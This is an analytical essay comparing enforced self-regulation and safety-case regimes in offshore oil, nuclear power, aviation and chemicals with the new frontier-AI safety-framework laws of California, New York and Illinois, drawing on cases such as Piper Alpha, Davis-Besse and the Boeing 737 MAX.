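# Enforced self-regulation in offshore oil, nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and banking as a precedent for frontier AI

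## What enforced self-regulation is, and how frontier AI laws use it

Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, a public regulator approves and checks them, and breaking them is an offence. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982 as a remedy for corporate crime. Offshore oil, nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and banking are all regulated at least partly in this way, with companies drafting safety plans or building risk models and the state holding them to the result. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that borrow from this method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law requires the largest developers to write and publish a safety framework, a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all their frontier models. People who argue over these laws cite the older industries as proof that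 the method works or that it fails, but they often have quite different arrangements in mind.

### The model

*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposes that the government compel each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft, and an agency approves it or sends it back as too lax. The agency may not approve rules that fall below the legislature's minimum standards. The company pays for its own inspectors, who work in a compliance group with some independence from management. Government inspectors mostly inspect that group, checking how tough it is and how many violators the company has disciplined. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Anyone who breaks the company's rules faces legal punishment, as if the state had written them.

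Ten years later, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explained that "enforced" has two senses. The state requires the firm to regulate itself, and the state can also enforce the rules that the firm writes. Voluntary self-regulation has neither feature. A voluntary code will stop violations that cost the company money, and some that neither cost nor save it money, but managers tend to ignore the code when compliance is expensive. Ayres and Braithwaite also distinguished enforced self-regulation from "coregulation", in which an industry association writes one set of rules for all its members under government oversight. They saw enforced self-regulation as a middle step between trusting firms and commanding them, in which a firm proposes its own standards because the state will otherwise impose harsher ones that fit it less well.

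Enforced self-regulation overlaps with a broader category, management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts regulation by the stage at which the state intervenes: detailed technical rules apply to a company's actions, performance standards to its outputs, and management-based regulation to its planning. Under management-based regulation, the law requires a company to analyse its risks and plan for them, but lets it choose the measures. Coglianese and Lazer noted the resemblance to Braithwaite's proposal, but in their category government approval of the plan is optional. Under the American food safety rules of the 1990s, for instance, a meat processor must identify the points in production where it can remove a hazard or cut it to an acceptable level, and set a limit for each, but does not need the regulator to approve its plan in advance. Federal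 inspectors can later review the plan and records, take samples, and find the company in violation if the plan is inadequate.

Some regimes require prior acceptance, meaning the regulator must agree to the company's plan before the company may operate, and others don't. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is about whether that step matters.

### Why let companies write the rules?

Companies know more than their regulators do. Braithwaite's best example is an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company. Head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year and warned the plant beforehand. Company inspectors can also do things that officials can't. One manager slipped deliberately weak samples into the laboratory's work to see whether his staff would report them or just write down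 100% strength.

This evidence shows what companies can do when they want to. Braithwaite drew it from interviews with executives, and his examples of thorough inspection came from the more reputable drug companies, which had commercial reasons to keep bad batches off the market. He clearly distinguished companies' ability to regulate themselves from their willingness to do so, and in his model the state's role is to make them willing.

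The other argument is that rules go out of date. Suppose researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen. An agency that writes one rule for everybody may spend years redrafting it while different industries object. Under Braithwaite's scheme, every company would have to tighten its own rules immediately, and willing companies would already be following their new rules while the agency negotiated with the rest. An agency could also let one drugmaker replace an old test with a better one without setting a precedent for firms that had no better test.

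Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation makes most sense where the state can't easily measure the harm it wants to prevent, and where firms or their technology vary too much for a single technical rule. The argument seems unusually strong for frontier AI, which meets both conditions because its worst harms are rare or have not happened yet, and its technology changes within months.

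### Weak rules and captured regulators

The obvious objection is that a company will write rules that suit it. Its lawyers will spend longer on the draft than any official will, and the agency will approve some provisions before anyone there understands their effect. Braithwaite conceded that there "can be no satisfactory answer to this criticism" and left the question to be settled by evidence. His partial answer was that companies also find loopholes in government rules, which are longer and more complicated, and that short rules for one company might make convictions easier.

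Coglianese and Lazer model the incentive more exactly. Let *M* be what the firm gains or loses by carrying out its plan, *C* the cost of planning, *P₁* the expected penalty for failing to plan, and *P₂* the expected penalty for planning and then not following through. Once a plan exists, the firm carries it out if *M* > −*P₂*, that is, if any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty. The firm makes a plan in the first place, roughly, if the expected value of *M*, minus *C*, is greater than −*P₁*.

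Sometimes a duty to plan is enough, because planning turns up measures that pay for themselves. Massachusetts law requires factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects. Coglianese and Lazer thought that firms more often gain from neither planning nor acting, in which case the state has to enforce both. Frontier AI probably fits this second case, at least for safeguards that delay a release and mostly benefit people outside the company.

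But enforcing the plan can also discourage firms from planning. For example, a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will earn it $1 million expects to gain $100,000, and will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something useful only to the public, on which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and would rather not plan. A company in this position also has a reason to hide what it finds. And if the state punishes only breaches of the rules a company wrote for itself, the company has a reason to write vague rules rather than precise ones. Braithwaite's safeguard against this was the agency's power to send the draft back.

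That power creates the problem of regulatory capture, where a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. Bargaining with one company at a time happens out of public view, and national campaigners are less likely to get involved in a single factory's permit than in a national standard. Braithwaite also noticed that officials who got on well with industry tended to be promoted, while the "anti-business firebrands" stayed junior. He thought local people could sometimes make up for absent campaigners, and mine safety officials told him that miners' protests had reversed the approval of some roof-support plans. For coal dust, he thought the danger of cosy deals was too great and wanted a single national limit with no negotiation. Ayres and Braithwaite later proposed giving public interest groups a formal place in the process, because the cooperation that makes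 the method work also makes capture likely.

### When should the method suit AI?

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, gave the clearest statement of the conditions. They recommended that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and let developers work out how to comply under close oversight. The regime would become more rule-based over time. They listed seven assumptions behind this advice:

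- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

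Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that if any of these assumptions is wrong, heavier use of rules might be better. The assumption about judging seems to matter most. It has to hold even though regulators know little, which is plausible because a person can spot a bad bridge design without being able to produce a good one. But regulators would still need technical experts. Schuett and colleagues therefore paired their advice with an urgent call to build up regulators' capacity and with close scrutiny by regulators and third parties, so a government that adopts the flexibility without the scrutiny is not following their recommendation.

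### Three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for "catastrophic risk", which roughly means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside assessors.

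The developer doesn't have to submit the framework to anyone for approval, and the act doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The act requires the developer to explain how it defines its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be, so a framework with lax thresholds would seem to comply as long as it covers the required topics and the developer follows it.

New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, although the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail", which California does not. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make rules, so New York could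 perhaps demand more of frameworks later without a new statute. For now, developers don't need the office's approval for their frameworks, but it must agree to the timetable if a developer wants to report on the risks of its internal models less often than every three months.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no such requirement in the other two laws. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. A compliance audit can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but it is less clear that it would catch one whose framework is poor.

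| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Prior acceptance | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who checks compliance | No required auditor; the state receives incident reports and risk summaries | No required auditor; a new state office receives the reports | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
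| Who enforces | Attorney General | The new office and the Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York penalties in the table come from BillTrack50's bill summary (2026), and the split in enforcement comes from Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

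SB 53 meets both of Ayres and Braithwaite's senses of "enforced". The state makes the developer regulate itself, and the penalty clause in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty is civil, but Braithwaite counted civil penalties as punishment for corporate crime. However, SB 53 doesn't require ratification. Without it, the law is management-based regulation that requires developers to make a plan and follow it, which is more like the meat-processing rules than Braithwaite's model. It is weaker than the meat rules in one respect, because it doesn't provide for inspectors. New York's law is much the same so far, and Illinois's comes closest to Braithwaite's model because it requires outside review.

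California's SB 53 also lacks two of Braithwaite's smaller safeguards. He wanted a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them, but SB 53 caps both penalties at $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. He also wanted to make it a crime for a compliance director to hide that managers had overruled the safety staff. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations but does not require them to report.

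*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. Companies design and disclose their practices, and government bodies verify the claims. That argument supports postponing approval but not verification, and the report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

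### Who can change the rule?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised in its own safety framework to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to unilateral pauses. It needed nobody's consent because it had written the promise itself. It may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on, and quick revision is one of the advantages claimed for the method. Still, a rule that a company can withdraw when it becomes restrictive protects the public much less than one that needs a regulator's agreement to change.

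California and New York deal with this through publicity. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may learn of it afterwards. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* likewise has a yearly review and a clause on material changes. California's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its framework or misleads the public about following it, but cannot refuse a revision. A developer that openly weakens a commitment and then keeps to the weaker version appears to comply with the law. Publicity does have some effect. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic cited the February decision. The statement hurts Anthropic's reputation but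 leaves the new framework in place.

The heads of the leading AI companies have looked to older industries for firmer forms of regulation. In 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited aviation. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared governing AI to nuclear governance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to self-regulation in the securities industry. Ayres and Braithwaite would mostly have called that coregulation, because an association writes and enforces rules for its members.

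An industry's name reveals little about how it is regulated, since one industry may have a strict approval step and hardly any inspection afterwards, and another the reverse. Ayres and Braithwaite reported that even in American nuclear power, the government monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities in a year. Four questions make the cases comparable. Who writes the plan? Who, if anyone, has to accept it before the company may go ahead? Who checks it in operation, and with what access? What happens if the plan is bad, and what happens if the company breaks it?

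## Safety cases in offshore oil and nuclear power

Britain regulated offshore oil with detailed government rules before 1988 and with company-written safety plans after 1992, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, and killed 167 people. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump. Other platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha.

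Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. Occidental's permit system was meant to stop anyone from starting equipment under repair, but staff often ignored its procedures, and managers took the lack of reported problems as a sign that it worked. The government's rules dealt with particular pieces of equipment and did little to make a company think about how one failure could lead to another. The Department of Energy, which regulated safety, was also responsible for oil production. One of its inspectors had visited the platform the month before the disaster and missed the faults in the permit system. Cullen thought these inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

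### The offshore regime

The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Regulations made in 1992 require the operator of each installation to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The operator must identify everything that could cause a major accident, and show that its safety management is adequate and that it has cut the risk to people "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

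Tony Barrell ran the new Offshore Safety Division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over from the Department of Energy in 1991. His *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* explained that a company may weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it. The company can refuse a measure only if it proves that these are out of all proportion to the risk.

The operator then sends the case to HSE. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to operate an installation without a case that HSE has accepted. Some companies objected that this went further than the rules for chemical plants on land, whose operators only had to supply information. Barrell replied that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration of safety and then not judge it. His reply applies equally to California's SB 53, which requires a framework but doesn't make anyone responsible for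 accepting it.

HSE's assessors challenged operators' safety cases before accepting them. By March 1995 they had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented it. About 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazard analysis. As a result, operators fitted new equipment and protected escape routes better against fire.

Once HSE accepts a case, the operator commits an offence if it doesn't follow the procedures in it. The operator must get HSE's acceptance again before it makes a material change, and must review the whole case at least every five years. Cullen wanted operators to audit themselves, and the regulator to review a selection of those audits, carry out its own and inspect the platforms. All this is very close to Braithwaite's model, including the use of state inspectors to check the company's own inspectors. The regime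 was also expensive, and the government promised to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. Barrell planned to expand from about 100 staff to 400.

### Did platforms become safer?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined two studies by its own staff with three by researchers from Aberdeen University. For the study of risk, HSE staff found thirteen safety cases with usable estimates of risk before and after planned improvements. Their combined estimate fell from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70%. Three platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of the fall. The same data imply a cut of roughly half on the other ten installations.

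These figures are predictions by the operators and their contractors, who produced both the "before" and the "after" numbers and hadn't finished all the work. An operator seeking acceptance of its safety case has an interest in showing a large improvement. The thirteen installations also held only about 8% of the offshore workforce.

The surveys included more direct questions about what had caused the change. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Of 1,102 workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. More than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases.

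HSE conceded that it couldn't separate the effect of the safety case from other changes after Piper Alpha. Companies had redesigned equipment on their own initiative, and the government had ordered emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, before the new regime existed. Some companies acted early because they knew from Cullen's report what was coming. The three old platforms were undergoing major rebuilding, partly for commercial reasons. Britain also introduced safety cases at the same time as a new regulator with far more money and staff, and no group of platforms stayed under the old system for comparison. If the regime did work, it's hard to separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the additional inspectors.

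Later figures are good but inconclusive. The trade magazine Oil and Gas Advancement reported eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15, and HSE (2022) counted four in the ten years to 2021. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The count also leaves out helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people in 2009. More importantly, little can be learned from ordinary fatal accidents about the risk of another disaster like Piper Alpha. If a regime halved the chance of a disaster expected once in fifty years, it would take a century or more of records to show it.

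Leaks of oil and gas are a better indicator, since a major fire usually starts with one. HSE recorded 91 in 2021. The number then rose, and HSE (2025) told its offshore advisory committee that it had risen again in 2024, with 29 leaks in the last quarter. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) gives unvalidated figures of 67 leaks in 2025, none of them major, and 17 in the first quarter of 2026. One of those 17 was a major release of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. The totals don't allow for changes in the number of platforms or the amount of oil they produce, so they are a rough guide to the trend.

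Inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed in 2024 as poor or worse, according to the training company Astutis's summary of HSE's report for that year, although every installation they visited should have had an accepted safety case. There were no deaths that year. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) warned that the regulator was still finding serious failures to seal off equipment properly before work on it, the kind of failure that led to the Piper Alpha leak.

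A regulator can also accept a safety case without catching a bad design. Shell's Penguins vessel released 95 kg of gas in April 2025, less than three months after it started up, and HSE's inspectors blamed "unsuitable plant design". According to The Chemical Engineer's *Shell advised to change ‘unsuitable’ North Sea platform design* (2026), Shell had received a warning about the flaw more than six years earlier.

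### Paper safety

A safety case can also become paperwork that argues for a conclusion its writers had already reached. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had signed it off the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and had treated the safety case as a matter of documenting its safety. They missed the danger that fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe, and BAE presented the work as finished when more than 40% of the hazards it had identified were still unresolved.

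Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thought they should instead look for ways it is unsafe, and she pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

Defenders mostly answer that this describes bad safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for a case that just rubber-stamps a decision. They argue that in a good one, engineers collect evidence about hazards from the start of the design, when it can still change what they build. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and have the equipment's users help write them. Nimrod also had no independent regulator. The Ministry of Defence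 owned the aircraft, flew it and approved its safety case, so the accident is poor evidence against a regime in which an outside body must approve the case.

Outside review can also make safety cases too long to be useful. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, safety consultants Thompson and Taylor (2018) described offshore cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that had become almost useless to people working on the platform. HSE's specialists each wanted enough detail to judge their own subject, and the regulations had grown from 17 to 41. Thompson and Taylor saw a method designed to make companies think turning into "tick box" compliance. They still wanted to keep the regime, and suggested a short version of the safety case for the workforce.

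Leveson's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) accept that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is difficult to produce because accidents are rare. Most practitioners think safety cases are effective, but they also write and review them.

### Nuclear licences in Britain

Britain introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, long before it required them offshore. An operator needs a site licence, which today comes from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and carries 36 standard conditions. Most of these require the operator to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for a subject such as maintenance, training or changes to the plant. The operator writes the arrangements itself, but ONR can require that particular ones get its approval. The operator then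 can't change those arrangements unless ONR agrees.

One licence condition requires the operator to use its safety case to work out the limits within which the plant is safe, such as a maximum temperature. These limits become operating rules that the operator must obey, and breaking a licence condition is a crime. A British nuclear operator therefore writes many of its own rules but can be prosecuted for breaking them, and the regulator can stop it from quietly weakening them. Anthropic faced no such obstacle when it dropped its pause commitments in February 2026.

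### Inspectors and peers in the United States

American nuclear plants face more detailed federal rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations resident inspectors at each plant, normally at least two, who work there every day with free access to the control room, records and staff. These inspectors are the most obvious precedent for proposals to embed evaluators in AI companies.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors added a second layer of oversight by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. It grades the plant and reports confidentially to the company's chief executive. Chief executives also learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, which makes a bad grade embarrassing. Joseph Rees,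 who wrote the standard history of INPO, called the companies "hostages of each other" because another serious accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the result as "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation", but one that depends on other institutions. INPO has close links to the mutual insurer that covers the plants. The NRC backs up both, since it can revoke a licence when pressure from other companies fails. INPO once helped to force out two top executives of a plant owner by passing damaging information to the NRC. It would have had much less power over them if there had been no regulator to tell.

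Both layers failed at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In March 2002 workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole in it about the size of a football. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water.

Rust and boric acid had been clogging filters and air coolers inside the reactor building, and a company report from 2000 included photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The resident inspectors knew about some of these symptoms but didn't connect them with corrosion of the lid. INPO's visiting teams missed the corrosion too. Both groups relied heavily on the company's assurances that it had inspected and cleaned the lid, and the company later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about this. Two layers of oversight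 give much less than double protection if both depend on the same information from the company.

The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. After another plant found dangerous cracks in the same kind of lid, NRC staff wanted reactors like Davis-Besse inspected by the end of 2001, and they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. That looks a lot like regulatory capture, even with inspectors permanently on site. Still, the company discovered the hole because the NRC had learned from the fault at the other plant and insisted on an inspection. Probably no single company would have applied lessons from other plants so reliably.

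Both countries' nuclear regulators have since come under political pressure to move faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In Britain, a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too cautious and costly, partly because of how people applied the ALARP test. It recommended a single commission to oversee the industry. These criticisms may well be fair, since an ALARP test with no clear limit can lead operators to spend a great deal of money for very little extra safety. But the American deadline increases the kind of pressure that the NRC gave in to at Davis-Besse.

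### What AI researchers take from these industries

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed the literature and found writers on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic that AI could build on "proven frameworks". "Proven" is too strong for safety cases. Buhl and colleagues make a more careful argument based mainly on how well the method suits the AI industry.

One proposal would have developers go beyond safety frameworks and write a safety case for each model. The developer would have to show that it followed its framework and why doing so makes the model safe enough. If the framework requires no extra safeguards for models below some capability threshold, the developer would have to defend that threshold in the safety case. Reviewers would start by assuming that the system is unsafe. This would address a gap in the new state laws, which don't rule out poor frameworks.

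Safety cases are favoured over specific rules when experts are unsure which measures work, rules are slow to change, and developers know more than regulators. These are also familiar reasons for letting companies write their own rules. Safety cases make more sense, too, when the activity is very risky and the requirement covers only a few developers, who can afford the cost. Buhl and colleagues think that most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, but are less sure about the level of risk because experts disagree. They also expect some disadvantages, since reviewing a case takes judgement, which could let regulators favour particular companies, and a regulator that never writes rules may not develop its own expertise. They suggest that governments could begin by collecting safety cases without any power to block a model, and add that power if the evidence of risk grows.

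They do not include the number and skill of reviewers among their conditions, because they think that rules and safety cases both require capacity, only at different stages. They treat it as a separate problem to solve first, and warn that safety cases may be inadvisable if such problems remain. The offshore history suggests giving reviewer capacity more weight, since HSE was hiring hundreds of people while it brought in the regime.

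The other difficulty is that an AI developer has less evidence to put in a safety case than an offshore engineer, who can draw on records of how often valves leak and gas ignites. Buhl and colleagues expected the first AI safety cases to argue that a model was not capable enough to do serious harm. As models improve, developers will have to argue instead that their safeguards work or that the model won't misuse its abilities, and in 2024 there were no established methods for showing either.

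Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In their view, most work on AI safety cases concentrates on release, when the developer argues that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They therefore argue that an AI safety case should cover choices about training data and methods, and continue until the developer retires the model. The record of other industries doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out these practices.

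This seems right, and it recalls the Occidental managers who heard of no problems and concluded that there were none. It is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do recommend building the case during development and updating it after release, though they say much less about it. Feakins and colleagues' treatment of ALARP also has a problem. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction would make the severity of the risk look infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem by letting a developer stop when further safety measures would be grossly disproportionate. But no safety measure would be disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability. A developer shouldn't make that choice alone.

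INPO appeals to people who doubt that governments will act soon. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. It concludes that industry bodies can improve safety by using companies' expertise and resources. It addresses recommendations to national regulators and to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

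The comparison is useful, but the Forum lacks most of what gave INPO its influence. It doesn't send teams to grade its members' safety, no mutual insurer backs it, and no regulator can take away a member's licence. American power companies also mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety information without helping a rival, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. AI developers might still come to depend on each other's safety if an accident at one company threatened them all, but the nuclear industry created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident.

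## Safety management systems in aviation and chemical plants

A safety case is an argument about one oil platform or reactor. Aviation regulators require a safety management system (SMS), which is a company's general procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. An American workplace-safety rule called process safety management (PSM) requires much the same of chemical plants. Companies mostly don't need a regulator to accept these procedures in advance, so both rules resemble the new AI laws more closely than the offshore regime does.

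### One hazard, step by step

The international standard for safety management systems (SMS) is Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which national regulators turn into law. The American version is Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied Part 5 to airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter operators, air tour operators and companies that both design and build aircraft. According to AIN's *FAA Issues SMS Rules Part 135 Operators* (2024), the extension covers about 1,848 charter and commuter operators but only 65 holders of design or production certificates.

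A safety management system has four components. The safety policy sets objectives and names an executive who controls the money and staff and is ultimately responsible for safety. Risk management means finding hazards and deciding what to do about them, and assurance means checking whether those decisions worked. Safety promotion covers training and communication.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which announced the extension, gives the example of a badly calibrated tool on an aircraft assembly line. Nobody notices until an airline's pilots report small, repeated problems with the flight controls. The airline must pass the warning to the manufacturer, which has to investigate the cause and rate the risk by its likelihood and severity. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer designs a control, such as more frequent tool inspections, and decides whether the risk would be acceptable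 with that control. It also traces the affected aircraft and sends their operators maintenance instructions. It then monitors the results and must repeat the process if the control isn't working.

Under the FAA's rules, the company makes most of the judgements about safety. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the current text of Part 5, requires a process for determining acceptable risk but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The FAA proposed that airlines submit their revised systems for acceptance, but later dropped the idea. Manufacturers need FAA approval for an implementation plan, but that plan only describes how they will meet the requirements.

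The evidence that SMSs improve safety is thin. The FAA estimated that the extension would cost $47.4 million a year, excluding the cost of fixing any hazards companies find, and did not quantify the benefits. It described its evidence from companies with voluntary systems as "anecdotal". It also identified 39 serious accidents among charter and air-tour operators from 2015 to 2019 that an SMS could have mitigated, but it made this judgement in hindsight. US airlines had an excellent safety record in the 2010s, but much of the improvement came before the 2015 rule.

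### Certification, delegation and the 737 MAX

Type certification, in which the government approves a product, is separate from a company's safety management system (SMS). The FAA may certify an aircraft design only if it finds that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets the government's minimum standards. An SMS can't replace that finding, because an SMS deals with how the company manages risk.

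The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to some of the manufacturer's employees, who make findings on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had roughly 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

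Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far. In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. On that assumption a malfunction in normal flight wouldn't be catastrophic, so Boeing could justify relying on one sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

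The FAA also didn't properly understand what MCAS had become. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators asked whether poor communication under delegation was partly to blame. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's certification work properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported such pressure.

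The committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republican members called the document partisan. Capture may partly explain the FAA's mistakes, but a regulator with too few specialists and incomplete information could have made the same mistakes without wanting to please Boeing.

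Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. If so, neither the government's standards nor the certification process was adequate for the new software. The international panel observed that as systems grow more complex, standards are less likely to cover every way the systems can interact, so compliance doesn't guarantee safety. This is a good reason to make companies look for hazards themselves, but the MAX also shows why a regulator needs to see what they find.

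Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which strengthened both company self-management and government certification. The law required manufacturers to have a safety management system, with a code of ethics and a confidential way for employees to report hazards. It also required them to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the agency a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf, and limited the delegation of certification for critical systems until the FAA had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react.

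### Boeing's own SMS

Boeing already had a voluntary SMS while the FAA was writing the new rule. An expert panel required by the 2020 act reported on Boeing's system in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Boeing's documents followed the international and FAA frameworks, but many employees didn't understand how the system worked or how to use it. Boeing kept changing its procedures, which added to the confusion. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

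On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair something nearby and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal, which would have prompted someone to check the bolts, but nobody did.

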